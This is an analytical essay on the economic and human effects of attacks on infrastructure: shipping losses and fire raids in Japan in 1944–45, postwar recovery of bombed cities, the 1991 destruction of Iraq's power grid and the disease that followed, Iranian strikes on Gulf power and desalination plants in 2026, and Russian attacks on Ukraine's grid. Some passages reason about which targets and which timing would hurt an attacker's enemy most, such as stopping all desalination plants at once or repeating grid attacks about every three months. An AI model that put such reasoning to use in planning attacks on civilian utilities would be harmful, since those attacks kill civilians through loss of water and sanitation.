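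Much of Germany's resilience came from taking materials and labour from households to replace what war industry lost. By 1944, there was little left that officials dared to take. Food rations fell, diphtheria and scarlet fever spread, and the yearly death rate in Bavarian towns rose from 122 per 10,000 people to 191 in 1944, the year German arms production peaked.

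## Japan, 1944–45: lost shipping, burned cities and the later recovery

Japan had much less slack than Germany. When the bombing of Germany began, the country still had idle machines, spare workers and conquered neighbours to draw on. Japan's war industry depended on materials from overseas, and submarines and aircraft had already cut off most of its ore and coal imports by March 1945, when American bombers began burning Japanese cities.

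The main evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which Air University Press reprinted together with the German report. The investigators reconstructed Japanese war production plant by plant and listed the date, place and cause of each merchant ship's loss.

### Shipping as the bottleneck

Japan and the nearby territories it controlled had almost no oil and no bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Japanese coal made poor coke for steelmaking unless mixed with stronger coal from the Asian mainland. Imports also supplied 19% of the calories people ate. All these imports came by sea, so merchant ships were a bottleneck, and submarines could attack them years before bombers could reach the factories.

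Japan's economy had about a tenth of the potential of the American one. Its heavy industry was new, with little unused plant and few skilled workers who could improvise. The economy had some room to grow at first because early victories delayed full mobilisation. National output rose by only 3% between 1940 and 1942, then by 22% in the next two years. By the summer of 1944 that room was gone. War spending took 52% of national output and food took half of the rest, while mines, railways and factories broke down for lack of maintenance.

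Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping, counting only ships over 500 tons, and built, captured or requisitioned another 4.1 million tons. It lost 8.9 million of these 10.1 million tons. Submarines caused 55% of the losses, aircraft 31% and mines 9%. The Survey wrote that little more than 10% of the "original tonnage" remained usable. By its own figures, 1.2 million tons remained, which is 12% of all the shipping Japan had during the war but 20% of the fleet it started with.

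Unlike a bombed factory, which can be repaired, a sunken ship usually has to be replaced. Japanese yards raised their output of merchant ships from 238,000 tons in 1941 to more than 1.8 million in 1944, and naval and merchant shipbuilding together used 35% of the country's steel. Until the end of 1942, new ships almost made up for the losses. After that, sinkings rose much faster than construction, and the shrinking fleet brought in less of the ore and coal needed to make steel for new ships.

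Convoys and detours, meant to protect the ships, cut the freight each ship moved by 43% in the last months of the war. Each defence against one kind of attack also increased exposure to another. Convoys gave some protection against submarines but made ships more vulnerable to aircraft. Ships that crowded into harbours to escape submarines were easy targets for carrier planes, while mines drove others out of shallow water to where submarines could operate.

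### Factories without materials

Oil imports began to fall in August 1943 and had stopped by April 1945. Japan had 43 million barrels of oil and oil products in storage at the end of 1941. About 2.8 million remained in July 1945, according to Survey figures cited by the historian Barton Bernstein (2023) in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*. The navy took its few remaining warships out of service or used them as anti-aircraft platforms. Fuel shortages also held back pilot training, and the average pilot's flying experience fell from at least 500 hours at the start of the war to just over 100 at the end.

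With good imported materials, Japan's steelworks could in theory have made 13.6 million tons of ingots in 1944. They made 5.9 million, down from a peak of 7.8 million the year before. In March 1945 officials reserved the remaining ships for food and salt, which ended iron ore imports and almost ended coal imports. The Survey estimated that the industry could have made at most 1.5 million tons a year from domestic materials.

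For a time, officials protected the most urgent production by diverting steel from tanks, trucks and civilian goods. Monthly aircraft output rose from 700 in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. By November, output of even the highest-priority products was falling. Bombers from the Mariana Islands began their raids late that month, so they could not have caused the downturn. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have reduced war production to 40–50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945.

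Food ran short more gradually. The average Japanese diet provided about 2,000 calories a day before the war, 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 by the summer of 1945. Miners and heavy industrial workers got more than the average, and other people got less. Food was short because imports had fallen, the army had drafted young farmers, fertiliser was scarce and fishing boats lacked fuel. Beriberi and tuberculosis became much more common, and undernourished workers missed more shifts.

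### What the fire raids added

Before 9 March 1945, bombers from the Marianas dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs. They flew at about 30,000 feet and aimed mostly at aircraft-engine plants, but less than 10% of the bombs hit the target areas. Even so, the raids convinced the Japanese that they would lose the plants, so they hurriedly moved production to tunnels and scattered sites that still lacked the necessary roads, rail links and power connections. Engine output, which was already falling because of a shortage of special steels, then collapsed.

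On the night of 9 March the bombers flew at about 7,000 feet, carried incendiaries and burned 15 square miles of Tokyo. By August, air attacks had destroyed some 40% of the built-up area of 66 cities and killed about 330,000 people, including those who died in the atomic bombings. Japan suffered about as much physical destruction as Germany, although the Allies dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan and 1.36 million tons on Germany.

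The Survey compared the productive capacity that each industry lost to bombing and dispersal with what it was still making in July 1945.

| Industry | Capacity lost | Output in July 1945, as a share of the 1944 peak | Main limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 83% | Under 15% (of 1943 output) | Imported crude oil |
| Aircraft engines | 75% | 25% | Bomb damage and unfinished dispersal |
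| Airframes | 60% | 40% | Dispersal, then bomb damage |
| Aluminium | 35% (all light metals) | 9% | Imported bauxite |
| Shipbuilding | 15% | 25% | Steel |

Shipyards lost little capacity, but their output fell by three-quarters because they had too little steel. Refineries lost most of their capacity, but by then they had hardly any oil left to refine. The Survey described the economy as "in large measure being destroyed twice over". Aircraft production was the main exception, because bombing and dispersal limited it more than shortages of materials did.

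Fires also did harm outside the large plants. Small factories, many of which supplied parts to bigger firms, produced half of Tokyo's industrial output, and their destruction held back production of radio and radar sets. About 8.5 million people, roughly a quarter of all city dwellers, fled or were evacuated. The share of working hours lost to absence, sickness, air-raid alerts and enforced idleness rose from 20% in 1944 to over 40% in July 1945, although hunger and missing materials also contributed.

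To estimate the overall effect of the raids, the Survey studied plants with more than 50 workers in 39 cities. By July 1945, output had fallen to 27% of its 1944 peak in damaged plants, 54% in undamaged ones and 35% in all plants together. The Survey took the difference between 54% and 35%, 19 percentage points, as a conservative estimate of the output lost to the raids. Undamaged plants had also lost workers and suppliers because of the raids, which would make the estimate too low. But some had received labour and materials meant for wrecked plants, which would make it too high. The Survey judged that the first error was at least as large as the second.

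The blockade estimate puts war production without bombing at 50–60% of its peak, while actual industrial output was about 40%. War production and industrial output are not quite the same measure, so the comparison is rough, but like the previous one, it suggests that Japan lost more production to the blockade than to the bombs.

The attackers largely left power stations and railways alone. They rejected power stations as targets because there were so many small ones, and electricity use halved mainly because demand fell. They had barely begun to attack the railways, which the Survey thought a mistake. It calculated that 650 bomber sorties could have cut the network at a ferry, a set of tunnels and 19 bridges and vulnerable stretches of line, stopping almost all remaining coal traffic. Bombing the repaired sections again would have taken up to one and a half times the original bomb tonnage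 every month. The estimate assumed slow repairs, but trains were running through Hiroshima 48 hours after the atomic bomb. Bridges would have taken longer to repair than track, but nobody tested the plan.

### Morale and obedience

The Survey interviewed a cross-section of Japanese civilians after the surrender, though its summary report does not give the sample size. The share who said they had doubted victory rose from about 2% in June 1944 to 10% in December, 19% in March 1945, 46% in June and 68% just before the surrender. More than half of these doubters gave air attacks other than the atomic bombs as the main reason, and a third gave military defeats. Sixty-four per cent of all interviewees said they had reached a point where they felt personally unable to go on with the war.

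As in Germany, people reported their earlier doubts only after defeat, so the monthly percentages are less exact than they look. The rise in doubt is plausible because hunger, raids and military defeats all grew worse at the same time. Morale fell almost as much in the countryside as in the cities, partly because evacuees spread discouragement and people everywhere could see American planes flying unopposed.

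As in Germany, despair did not lead to revolt. The police and a tradition of obedience kept people compliant, and the Emperor largely escaped the criticism directed at other leaders. The Survey thought most Japanese would probably have faced death passively if the Emperor had ordered them to continue the war.

### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

The Survey's most disputed conclusion was that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* points out that this forecast assumed a steep increase in conventional bombing, from 42,700 tons in July to a planned 115,000 tons a month.

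Historians have objected that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders do not support such a confident forecast. Its account of the final weeks supports their objection. The six members of the Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet, were split three to three on whether to accept unconditional surrender. They remained split after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, until the Emperor decided for surrender. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Suzuki, the prime minister, later said that the atomic bombs had given him the opportunity he needed to overcome the military leaders. This doesn't prove that Japan would have fought into 1946, but it makes the Survey's "certainly" hard to defend.

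The Survey was also better equipped to count ships than to judge political testimony. It employed no professionally trained historians, according to *The Levers of Influence*, a chapter in a biography of the Survey director Paul Nitze.

Bernstein doubts that anyone can date a surrender from economic figures. Leaders who fear disgrace or punishment may hold out long after the figures point to defeat. He quotes another Survey volume's statement that "the recognition of the defeat is a political act".

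Even after losing most of its industrial output, Japan might still have had enough fuel to fight one very costly battle. Using Survey data, Bernstein calculates that it would have had about 608,000 barrels of aviation fuel on 1 November, roughly ten times what 11,000 suicide flights needed. American investigators found only 316,000 barrels, scattered among caves and hundreds of other hiding places, and it is unclear how much could have reached the airfields in time. Bernstein thinks the war might well have ended before November if the Americans had softened their terms and waited for Soviet entry while the blockade and bombing continued.

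### Recovery after the attacks stopped

Japan's bombed cities recovered surprisingly well in peacetime. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein used the raids to test theories of why cities differ in size. If size results from accumulated chance, a city that loses many people should stay smaller than it would have been. If size depends on lasting advantages such as a good location, the city should grow unusually fast until it regains its former relative size. They examined regional populations from the Stone Age onwards and the relative sizes of cities before and after the bombing, and found that even large temporary shocks did not change city size in the long run.

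City populations took about two decades to return to their pre-war trends, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. A follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that bombed cities typically also regained their share of manufacturing, and even the same industries. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found that in Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts, the old distribution of activity across the city returned within five years.

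Population is a limited measure of recovery. About 6.6 million soldiers and civilians returned to Japan from overseas after 1945, so a city's population could recover even if its former residents did not return. Recovery also varied between countries. Broadstreet describes a German study in which West German cities followed the Japanese pattern but East German cities did not.

Vietnam is a harder test because it was much poorer and suffered far heavier bombing. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) examines whether bombing left some places in a poverty trap, too poor to save and invest enough to recover. It matches American military records of bombs, missiles and rockets from 1965 to 1975 with later living conditions in 584 districts. About 70% of the ordnance fell on a tenth of the districts.

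The Americans might have bombed places that were already poorer or richer than others, so a simple comparison could mislead. Miguel and Roland therefore controlled for soil, climate, altitude and pre-war population density. They also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. Foreign powers had negotiated that line in 1954, so distance from it should have had little to do with a district's economic prospects. This assumption is reasonable, but ground fighting was also heaviest near the border, so the method cannot cleanly separate the effects of bombing from those of the rest of the war.

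Miguel and Roland found that by 2002 bombing had no robust adverse effect on poverty rates, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. Heavily bombed areas had somewhat lower consumption in 1992–93, but it then grew faster than elsewhere. Extra state investment in these areas in the early 1980s probably helped.

Comparing districts within one country cannot reveal a loss they all share. Miguel and Roland note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though differences in policy may explain much of the gap. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reaches a gloomier conclusion about neighbouring Laos, linking the legacy of American bombing to slow growth and lasting poverty.

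Above all, the attacks on Japan and Vietnam had ended before the recoveries these studies measured. Even a repair that takes twenty years can be completed if nobody strikes again. Leuna's early repairs took only weeks, but repeated attacks kept its output close to zero for most of the campaign. Peace also removed Japan's main bottleneck by letting ships bring in oil, ore and food again, and it gave the country access to foreign capital. Vietnam had less outside help at first because foreign aid fell sharply after the war, and market reforms came only in the late 1980s. Consumption in its most heavily bombed areas still lagged about seventeen years after the fighting ended.

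## Iraq in 1991 and the Gulf in 2026: attacks on power and water

In the Second World War, Allied bombers largely left German and Japanese power stations alone. When an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, it attacked Iraq's power stations from the first night and blacked out most of the country within days. The blackout had little visible effect on the fighting, but it stopped the water pumps and sewage works that a largely urban population depended on. Since February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones have put both power and water at risk in the Gulf states, which need power to turn seawater into most of their drinking water.

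### How Iraq lost its electricity

The fullest American account of the 1991 attacks is the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). The US Air Force commissioned the survey after the war and modeled it partly on the 1945 survey of Germany. Its staff had no Iraqi records, so they worked from strike data, photographs and the reports of engineers who visited the damaged power stations.

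Iraq had about 25 major power stations with a capacity of 9,500 megawatts. Demand had never exceeded about 5,160 megawatts, so almost half the capacity was spare. But the stations supplied the country through a grid with more than 140 transformer stations, and a generator cut off from that grid was of little use.

In roughly the first two days of the 43-day campaign, aircraft and cruise missiles hit 11 power stations and seven transformer stations. By the end, they had hit 18 power stations and nine transformer stations, and about 88% of Iraq's generating capacity was damaged or cut off. The rest belonged to small stations that could probably supply only their own neighbourhoods. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) puts the remaining output even lower, at under 300 megawatts. The attacks on electricity took 215 American sorties, about 1% of the total.

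Some Iraqi power stations stopped supplying electricity even though bombs had not destroyed them. At several stations around Baghdad, most of the generators survived the first attacks, but the damage cut them off from the grid. The manager of the Nasiriyah station disconnected it on 19 January although it could still have produced power. Iraqi engineers shut down stations to protect them from disturbances on the grid, or in the hope that the bombers would not target them.

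The coalition also attacked repeatedly, hitting most power stations two to five times and the Hartha station in Basra 13 times. A hydroelectric station near Samarra was apparently idle when the war began, and the coalition attacked it when its operators started it in late January. Iraq's engineers had no chance to make the kind of partial recovery that Leuna's workers managed between raids.

President Bush wanted to limit lasting damage to the Iraqi economy, so planners intended to hit transformer yards and control buildings and spare the generator halls. But crews hit the generator halls and boilers about as often as the transformers. The halls were large and obvious targets, and the written guidance did not reach every unit until early February. Planners also assumed that Saddam Hussein would fall and that the coalition could then supply spare parts to a new government. He stayed in power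 and the United Nations kept its sanctions on Iraq, so engineers had to repair the generator halls and boilers without those parts.

### Repair with salvaged parts

On 27 February 1991 a senior Iraqi engineer said that air raids had destroyed all ten of Baghdad's substations and that full supply would take at least a year to restore. Reuters, which reported this in *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, could not confirm the claim about the substations. Some power returned much sooner.

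The best evidence on the first six months comes from the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). The team's 87 researchers visited Iraq's thirty largest cities between 23 August and 5 September 1991 without government supervision. The table combines their figures with the wartime estimates and a Harvard team's estimate reported in a blog post, Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016).

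| Date | Working capacity, megawatts | Share of pre-war capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 9,500 | 100% |
| End of the bombing, February 1991 | Under 300 to about 1,140 | 3–12% |
| First months after the ceasefire | About 1,900–2,400 | 20–25% |
| Late August 1991 | About 3,500 | 37% |

Because Iraq had so much spare capacity, the August figure was 68% of the 1990 peak load. Engineers reached this level using only improvised methods and parts salvaged from wrecked equipment. Much of the work fell below normal construction standards and was likely to break down. By September they had used up the salvageable parts, and Iraq could not make new ones for stations that European, Japanese and North American firms had built.

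Even so, Baghdad's main power station was reportedly working at 90% of its pre-war capacity by mid-1992, although Western observers had first expected repairs to take two years. The capital got through a very hot summer without a blackout. The Gulf War Air Power Survey takes these details from a newspaper report and adds that the government gave Baghdad priority over the rest of the country. An undated Washington Institute analysis found that the power system met current demand, but noted that demand had fallen because much of heavy industry was idle.

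The grid's recovery began after the coalition had stopped bombing. If output rose from almost nothing to 37% in six months, full repair at that pace would have taken about 16 months. By the repair formula, an attacker could then have held average output near 10% by repeating the whole attack about every three months. This estimate is rough because the formula describes a single plant. It is probably too high, because engineers had already stripped the wrecks for parts and would have repaired a second round of damage more slowly.

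### From power cuts to disease

A city needs electricity to draw water from a river, treat it and pump it through the mains, and to treat sewage. When the pumps stop, pressure in the mains falls and dirty water can seep in through cracks.

The International Study Team found every stage of this failure. Power shortages had stopped sewage treatment in Baghdad and southern Iraq, and raw sewage was flowing into the rivers people used for drinking water. In five of the seven governorates the team surveyed, more than 60% of people no longer had tap water at home because pressure was too low. Some people dug down to the water mains and drank from the holes, which were often next to leaking sewage pipes. Of 158 household water samples, 106 were grossly contaminated with coliform bacteria, a sign of sewage.

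Besides electricity, water treatment plants lacked spare parts and chlorine, which sanctions and the collapse of trade had made scarce. These two shortages were the main reasons that only one of the 18 plants the team inspected worked at full capacity. A plant that had power but no chlorine could deliver plenty of water, but it would be unsafe.

The differences between regions are the best evidence that water caused much of the disease. After Baghdad's water supply improved, the risk of infectious disease there fell substantially, while southern Iraq still had epidemic or near-epidemic levels. Baghdad was also the only place where more than half of the water samples tested negative. But Baghdad had other advantages, including better access to the government's goods, so water may not explain the whole difference.

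At the same time, hospitals lacked fluids for patients with cholera and antibiotics for typhoid, and sewage had backed up into the wards of several hospitals. A nationwide survey cited in *Effects of armed conflict on child health and development*, a systematic review, found that deaths from diarrhoea rose from 2.1 to 11.9 per 1,000 person-years after the war began.

The team feared that water and sewage services would fall to 5–10% of capacity within months. This seems to have been too pessimistic for drinking water, since the Washington Institute later described purification systems as working again, but the sewage system was still malfunctioning.

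### Counting the deaths

The International Study Team measured child mortality by interviewing mothers in 9,034 randomly chosen households across Iraq. Interviewers asked when each child was born and whether and when any had died. Mortality among children under five was 27.8 per 1,000 live births in January–August 1990 and 104.4 in the same months of 1991. The team called this a rise of 380%, but the rate became about 3.8 times as high, a rise of about 276%.

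Infant mortality in the same survey ranged from 19.7 to 29.5 per 1,000 in the three years before the war, and then reached 80. Chance could hardly explain so large an increase, but it is much harder to say what caused it. The 1991 period included the bombing and the uprisings that followed, and sanctions were in force throughout. Food prices had risen to at least sixteen times their earlier level, and rations covered at most half of what people needed. Malnourished children are more likely to die of diarrhoea, so even a perfect count couldn't fully separate deaths due to hunger from deaths due to dirty water.

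Estimates for all ages have the same problem. William Arkin of Greenpeace estimated 70,000–90,000 excess civilian deaths between April and December 1991 and attributed them mainly to the lack of power for water and sewage treatment. Greenpeace estimated that bombs directly killed 2,278 civilians. If both figures are roughly right, about 30 to 40 civilians died later for each one killed in the raids. The Gulf War Air Power Survey describes Arkin's source as a survey of some 90,000 households. This may be a mistake for the 9,034 households surveyed by the International Study Team, in which case the estimate rests on a sample a tenth as large.

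The Gulf War Air Power Survey disputed who was to blame, arguing that Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait, favored party officials and Baghdad after the war, and refused the terms on which Iraq could have sold oil to buy food and medicine. These points concern responsibility and don't weaken the evidence that people fell ill because pumps and sewage works had stopped. The air force that commissioned the survey had also carried out much of the bombing, while Arkin worked for a campaigning organisation. In June 1991, *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991) reported that Pentagon officials now more readily acknowledged the severe effects on civilians.

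Later estimates of child deaths cover more years and disagree even more. According to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, one group estimated that war and sanctions killed 380,000–480,000 children under five in 1991–98. Another found no more than 68,000 excess deaths in 1991–96. The two extra years cannot explain a gap this large, which the first group attributed to different data and assumptions. Neither figure measures the effect of the attack on the grid alone, because both include years of sanctions.

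### Did the blackout help to win the war?

Coalition planners expected that cutting the power would force Iraq's leaders and air defences to switch to back-up generators. They also thought it might disable telephone exchanges and make people in Baghdad lose faith in a government that could not keep the lights on. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that the attacks did force the government and army onto back-up power, but found no hard evidence that this hampered the leadership or changed public attitudes.

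Iraq's communications held up better than expected, even though the coalition also bombed them directly. Saddam Hussein could apparently still send his troops in Kuwait a general order to withdraw on 25 February, the day after the ground offensive began. The timing suggests that the offensive influenced his decision more than the loss of power did. However, a US defence department study quoted by Griffith credits the early loss of power with weakening Iraq's response to the attacks. Some confusion in the first days is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

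Griffith, a US Air Force officer, saw some of the back-up power himself after the Iraqis shot him down on 19 January and held him in Baghdad until March. Most of the buildings they took him to were dark, but the military intelligence headquarters had light, heating and a working kitchen, and one prison had a working lift. Bob Simon, an American television reporter whom the Iraqis also held, remembered no electricity in any of his prisons. Their accounts are consistent with the government choosing which buildings got power, though both men saw only a few.

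Griffith compared attacks on national power systems since the Second World War and identified four purposes: to lower civilian morale, to put pressure on leaders, to hamper armed forces and to reduce war production. He thought only reducing war production was a sound aim, and only in a long war against a country that could not import what it needed. Leaders who have committed themselves to a war fear the political consequences of backing down more than the loss of power stations. Armies have their own generators and get priority for whatever power the grid still produces.

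The Korean War supports this view. In June 1952, American aircraft began attacks that destroyed 11 of North Korea's 13 generating facilities and blacked out the country for two weeks. China and the Soviet Union sent technicians, most military supplies came from abroad anyway, and the war went on for another year.

In December 1972 North Vietnam's working power stations could produce only 115 megawatts, about 1% of Iraq's capacity in 1991. American bombing eliminated most of the country's generating capacity, but about 2,000 portable generators served priority users, factories went back to hand tools, and many people were used to candles and oil lamps.

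Iraqis could not easily go back to older methods, because a city of 4.5 million people cannot replace its sewage pumps with hand tools. A United Nations mission in March 1991, quoted by Human Rights Watch, wrote that the bombing had returned a highly urbanised country to a pre-industrial age but with "all the disabilities of post-industrial dependency".

Griffith's conclusion is about what helps an attacker win a war. He also considered the civilian death toll severe, and counted it as a reason for the United States not to bomb power grids. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians, or did not care whether they died, would weigh the same evidence differently. The government and the army were the best protected against a blackout, while households that depended on public water were the least protected.

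### Iran's attacks on the Gulf states

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at its Arab neighbours, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. By 30 July, Iran and groups it backs in Iraq had carried out at least 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in six Gulf states, according to ACLED, an organisation that records political violence (*The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit*, 2026).

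| Country | Attacks | Of which on energy sites | Caused damage | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 49 | 18 | 40 | 9 |
| Kuwait | 43 | 25 | 38 | 5 |
| Bahrain | 34 | 8 | 23 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 |
| Qatar | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Oman | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All six | 172 | 83 | 122 | 49 |

Energy sites, which here include oil, gas, power and desalination plants, made up 48% of the targets. Airports and ports made up 27%, other commercial sites such as factories, tower blocks and data centres 19%, and government and diplomatic buildings 6%. ACLED names data centres among the targets in the Emirates. Unlike the operators of a waterworks, data centre operators can run the same services on computers in another country if they already keep copies of the data there.

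The attacks came in bursts. ACLED records 150 in the 40 days before a ceasefire in April, four in the next ten weeks, and 18 between 18 June and the end of July. Most sites therefore had time for repairs. *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (MarineLink, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in October, counts at least 135 attacks on 84 sites in seven and a half months, or about 1.6 per site. This total is lower than ACLED's but covers a longer period, so Reuters and ACLED must define an attack differently.

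Fujairah, an Emirati oil port outside the strait, was an exception. Iran struck it at least 19 times, nearly as many as the 22 attacks on Leuna. The strikes stopped the port's operations for weeks. But ACLED found no attacks on infrastructure in the Emirates between 18 June and 30 July, so Fujairah, unlike Leuna, had a pause in the attacks.

Iran also chose targets that are hard to replace. At Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plant, it hit two of the "cold boxes" that hold the equipment that liquefies gas. On a Saudi pipeline that bypassed the strait, it burned out one pumping station and damaged two more. Some of the equipment was only a few metres across or hidden under a roof. Sajjadian and Leber (2026), in *In the War with Iran, Targeting Energy Infrastructure Has Outsized Impact*, write that plants and pipelines can be repaired quickly, and that pollution lasts longer. Quick repair is realistic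 for a burst pipe but doubtful for specialised equipment like this.

Gulf governments try to hide the results of attacks. Several have made it illegal to share certain pictures of damage, and Bahrain told Reuters that such material could help an enemy assess or plan further attacks. At least 34 official statements attributed damage to debris from weapons that air defences had shot down. Secrecy may well slow an attacker who learns from results, but it also makes ACLED's figures on damage and interceptions less certain than they look.

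### Desalination and the limits of stored water

Desalination, which removes salt from seawater, supplies about 90% of drinking water in Kuwait, 86% in Oman and 70% in Saudi Arabia, according to *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant* (Hammerschlag, 2026). The most common method, reverse osmosis, uses a lot of electricity to force the water through very fine membranes. When treatment failed in Iraq, cities could still draw dirty water from rivers, but Kuwait has no river to draw from. Kuwait also makes electricity and fresh water at shared sites, so a single hit can reduce both.

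Both sides attacked desalination plants early in the war. The United States and Israel denied responsibility for a strike on an Iranian plant, and Iran denied the attacks that followed on plants in the Emirates and Bahrain. Such attacks then largely stopped. Sajjadian and Leber think the governments tacitly understood what would happen if the Gulf states lost their water. This restraint broke down on 17 July, when Iranian strikes damaged many generating units at a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant. The next day another attack set fire to a plant and forced several more units offline (Gambrell and Ezzidin, *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack*, 2026). By 20 July Kuwait's power and water plants had been attacked four days in a row (Naharnet, *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday*, 2026).

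Reports from that week describe fires, damaged units and repairs, but not a general loss of tap water. The attacks disabled some units at a plant and left others running. *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks including on infrastructure* (Naharnet, 2026) reports that the electricity ministry asked people to ration power. Rationing freed some power for pumps and other essential users. The campaign was also small. ACLED counts only ten attacks on Kuwaiti infrastructure of all kinds between 18 June and the end of July.

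Stored water gives crews time to repair desalination plants, and they have much more time if some plants keep running. Suppose a country has five days' normal consumption in its tanks and loses 40% of its desalination. The tanks can cover the shortfall for 12.5 days. If people also use a fifth less water, the shortfall halves and the tanks last 25 days. If every plant stops, the same tanks last five days, or a little over six with the same savings. An attacker therefore gains far more from stopping all the plants at once than from damaging them one after another, and the attacks on Kuwait never came close to stopping them all.

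Bargaining seems to have protected some countries better than air defences did. The Emirates restored flights and trade with Iran after the April ceasefire while keeping their ties with the United States and Israel, and the attacks on their infrastructure stopped, at least until the end of July. Kuwait and Bahrain stayed hostile, carried out attacks on Iran in early July and came under attack again. Iran's coercion of the Emirates seems to have partly worked, though attacks on civilian life seldom succeed as coercion. But Iran's hold on the strait may also have influenced Emirati leaders, who had their own reasons to want trade back. Either way, Iran varied its targets according to how governments behaved, which is a clear sign that it was open to bargaining.

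The threat had not ended by autumn. In October Iran struck a Saudi airport on four days in a single week, Reuters found.

### Damage inside Iran

Much less is known about Iran's own losses. American and Israeli strikes on oil sites in Tehran on 7 March covered the city of more than ten million people in toxic smoke. On 17 July the energy ministry acknowledged attacks on power infrastructure for the first time, when it asked people in the hot southern provinces to use less electricity, but it did not say what the attackers had hit. The next day state television reported an American strike on a power and desalination plant at Bonji, on the coast of the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump had renewed threats to bomb power stations and bridges to make Iran loosen its hold on the strait.

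These reports give no figures for lost generation, the number of people without water or repair times. Iran had shut down almost all internet access and had only recently begun to restore it by late July. Much of the reliable evidence comes from satellite images, which can show a burnt building but not whether nearby homes have running water. Many coastal communities in Iran drink desalinated water, so some may have suffered shortages that nobody outside Iran has recorded. In Iraq, the full effect of the blackout on children became clear only after researchers went from house to house, six months after the bombing stopped.

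## Ukraine, 2022–26: how Russia's attacks on the grid changed

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system for more than four years, whereas the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's for six weeks. That has given Russia time to see how Ukrainian engineers cope with attacks on one kind of target and then try another. It began with the high-voltage substations that connect the grid, then moved on to power stations in 2024 and gas production in 2025. In the winter of 2025–26, it attacked power stations, substations and heating plants at the same time.

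DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, counts 64 "massive" attacks (coordinated strikes with tens to hundreds of weapons) between the invasion in February 2022 and early 2026. Russia used about 2,900 missiles and 12,700 drones in these attacks, more than four-fifths of them since the start of 2025. The count excludes the smaller strikes that hit energy sites almost every day, especially near the front.

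### Substations in the first winter

In the first months of the war Russia bombed refineries and fuel depots, and Ukraine switched to imported fuel. Russia began mass attacks on the grid across the country on 10 October 2022, when it launched 84 missiles, according to *On the verge of blackout* (2023) by OSW, a Polish institute that studies eastern Europe. OSW thought that Russia aimed most of its missile attacks that autumn at high-voltage substations. Ukraine had some spare transformers for them, but too few.

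The table covers six of the twelve missile attacks between October and mid-January. The missile figures come from an OSW chart based on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, which had reason to overstate its interceptions.

| Date (2022) | Missiles that got through | Missiles shot down | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | 39 | 45 | Unstable grid over half the country, for less than a day |
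| 15 November | 21 | 75 | About 10 million customers without power |
| 23 November | 16 | 51 | Two-thirds of customers without power |
| 5 December | 9 | 61 | New power cuts in all regions |
| 16 December | 16 | 60 | National electricity use down by more than half |
| 29 December | 16 | 54 | Fewer problems than after earlier attacks |

The number of missiles that got through is a poor guide to the damage. The 16 missiles that got through on 23 November 2022 did far more harm than the 39 on 10 October. They split the grid into several parts, and Ukrenergo, the state grid company, had to stop every working nuclear reactor in the country for the first time since independence. OSW's *Kremlin energy blackmail. 274th day of the war* (2022) reports that the attack hit at least 16 energy sites and also blacked out part of Moldova.

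The effect was greater partly because damage had accumulated, as engineers had made only provisional repairs to most of the substations. Russia may also have chosen its targets better. *Ukraine Races to Restore Power Grid Post-Russia Strikes as Winter Comes* (The Moscow Times, 2022) reports that after the attack of 5 December, the head of Ukrenergo had "no doubt" that the Russian military had consulted others. But another 16 missiles got through on 29 December and did much less harm, so any improvement in targeting was uneven.

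Russia repeatedly attacked the same sites from the start. By December it had attacked 35% of the critical sites on the high-voltage grid, and 70% of those more than once. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2023) found that by spring missiles and drones had damaged or destroyed 42 of 94 vital high-voltage transformers in government-held territory. More than half of the 42 had been attacked repeatedly, which thwarted repairs. Still, the attacks were too far apart to keep the country without power. After the attack on 23 November, engineers needed a week to restore power to 80% of the customers who had lost it, and the next large missile attack came 12 days after the first.

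By April 2023 Russia had fired over 1,200 missiles and drones at the energy system. About 250 hit Ukrenergo's sites and 43% of the grid was damaged, according to company figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrenergo*. The average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity that winter, according to an estimate in UNDP's *Uncovering the reality of Ukraine's decimated energy infrastructure* (2023). Ukraine's national output was 35% lower than a year earlier in August and September 2022, and 41% lower in November, so the strikes may account for about six percentage points of the November drop.

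OSW thought that Russia wanted to force Ukraine to surrender by causing a permanent national blackout. The campaign had no visible coercive effect. In a December 2022 poll, 85% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until they had liberated the whole country, almost the same as the 87% in September.

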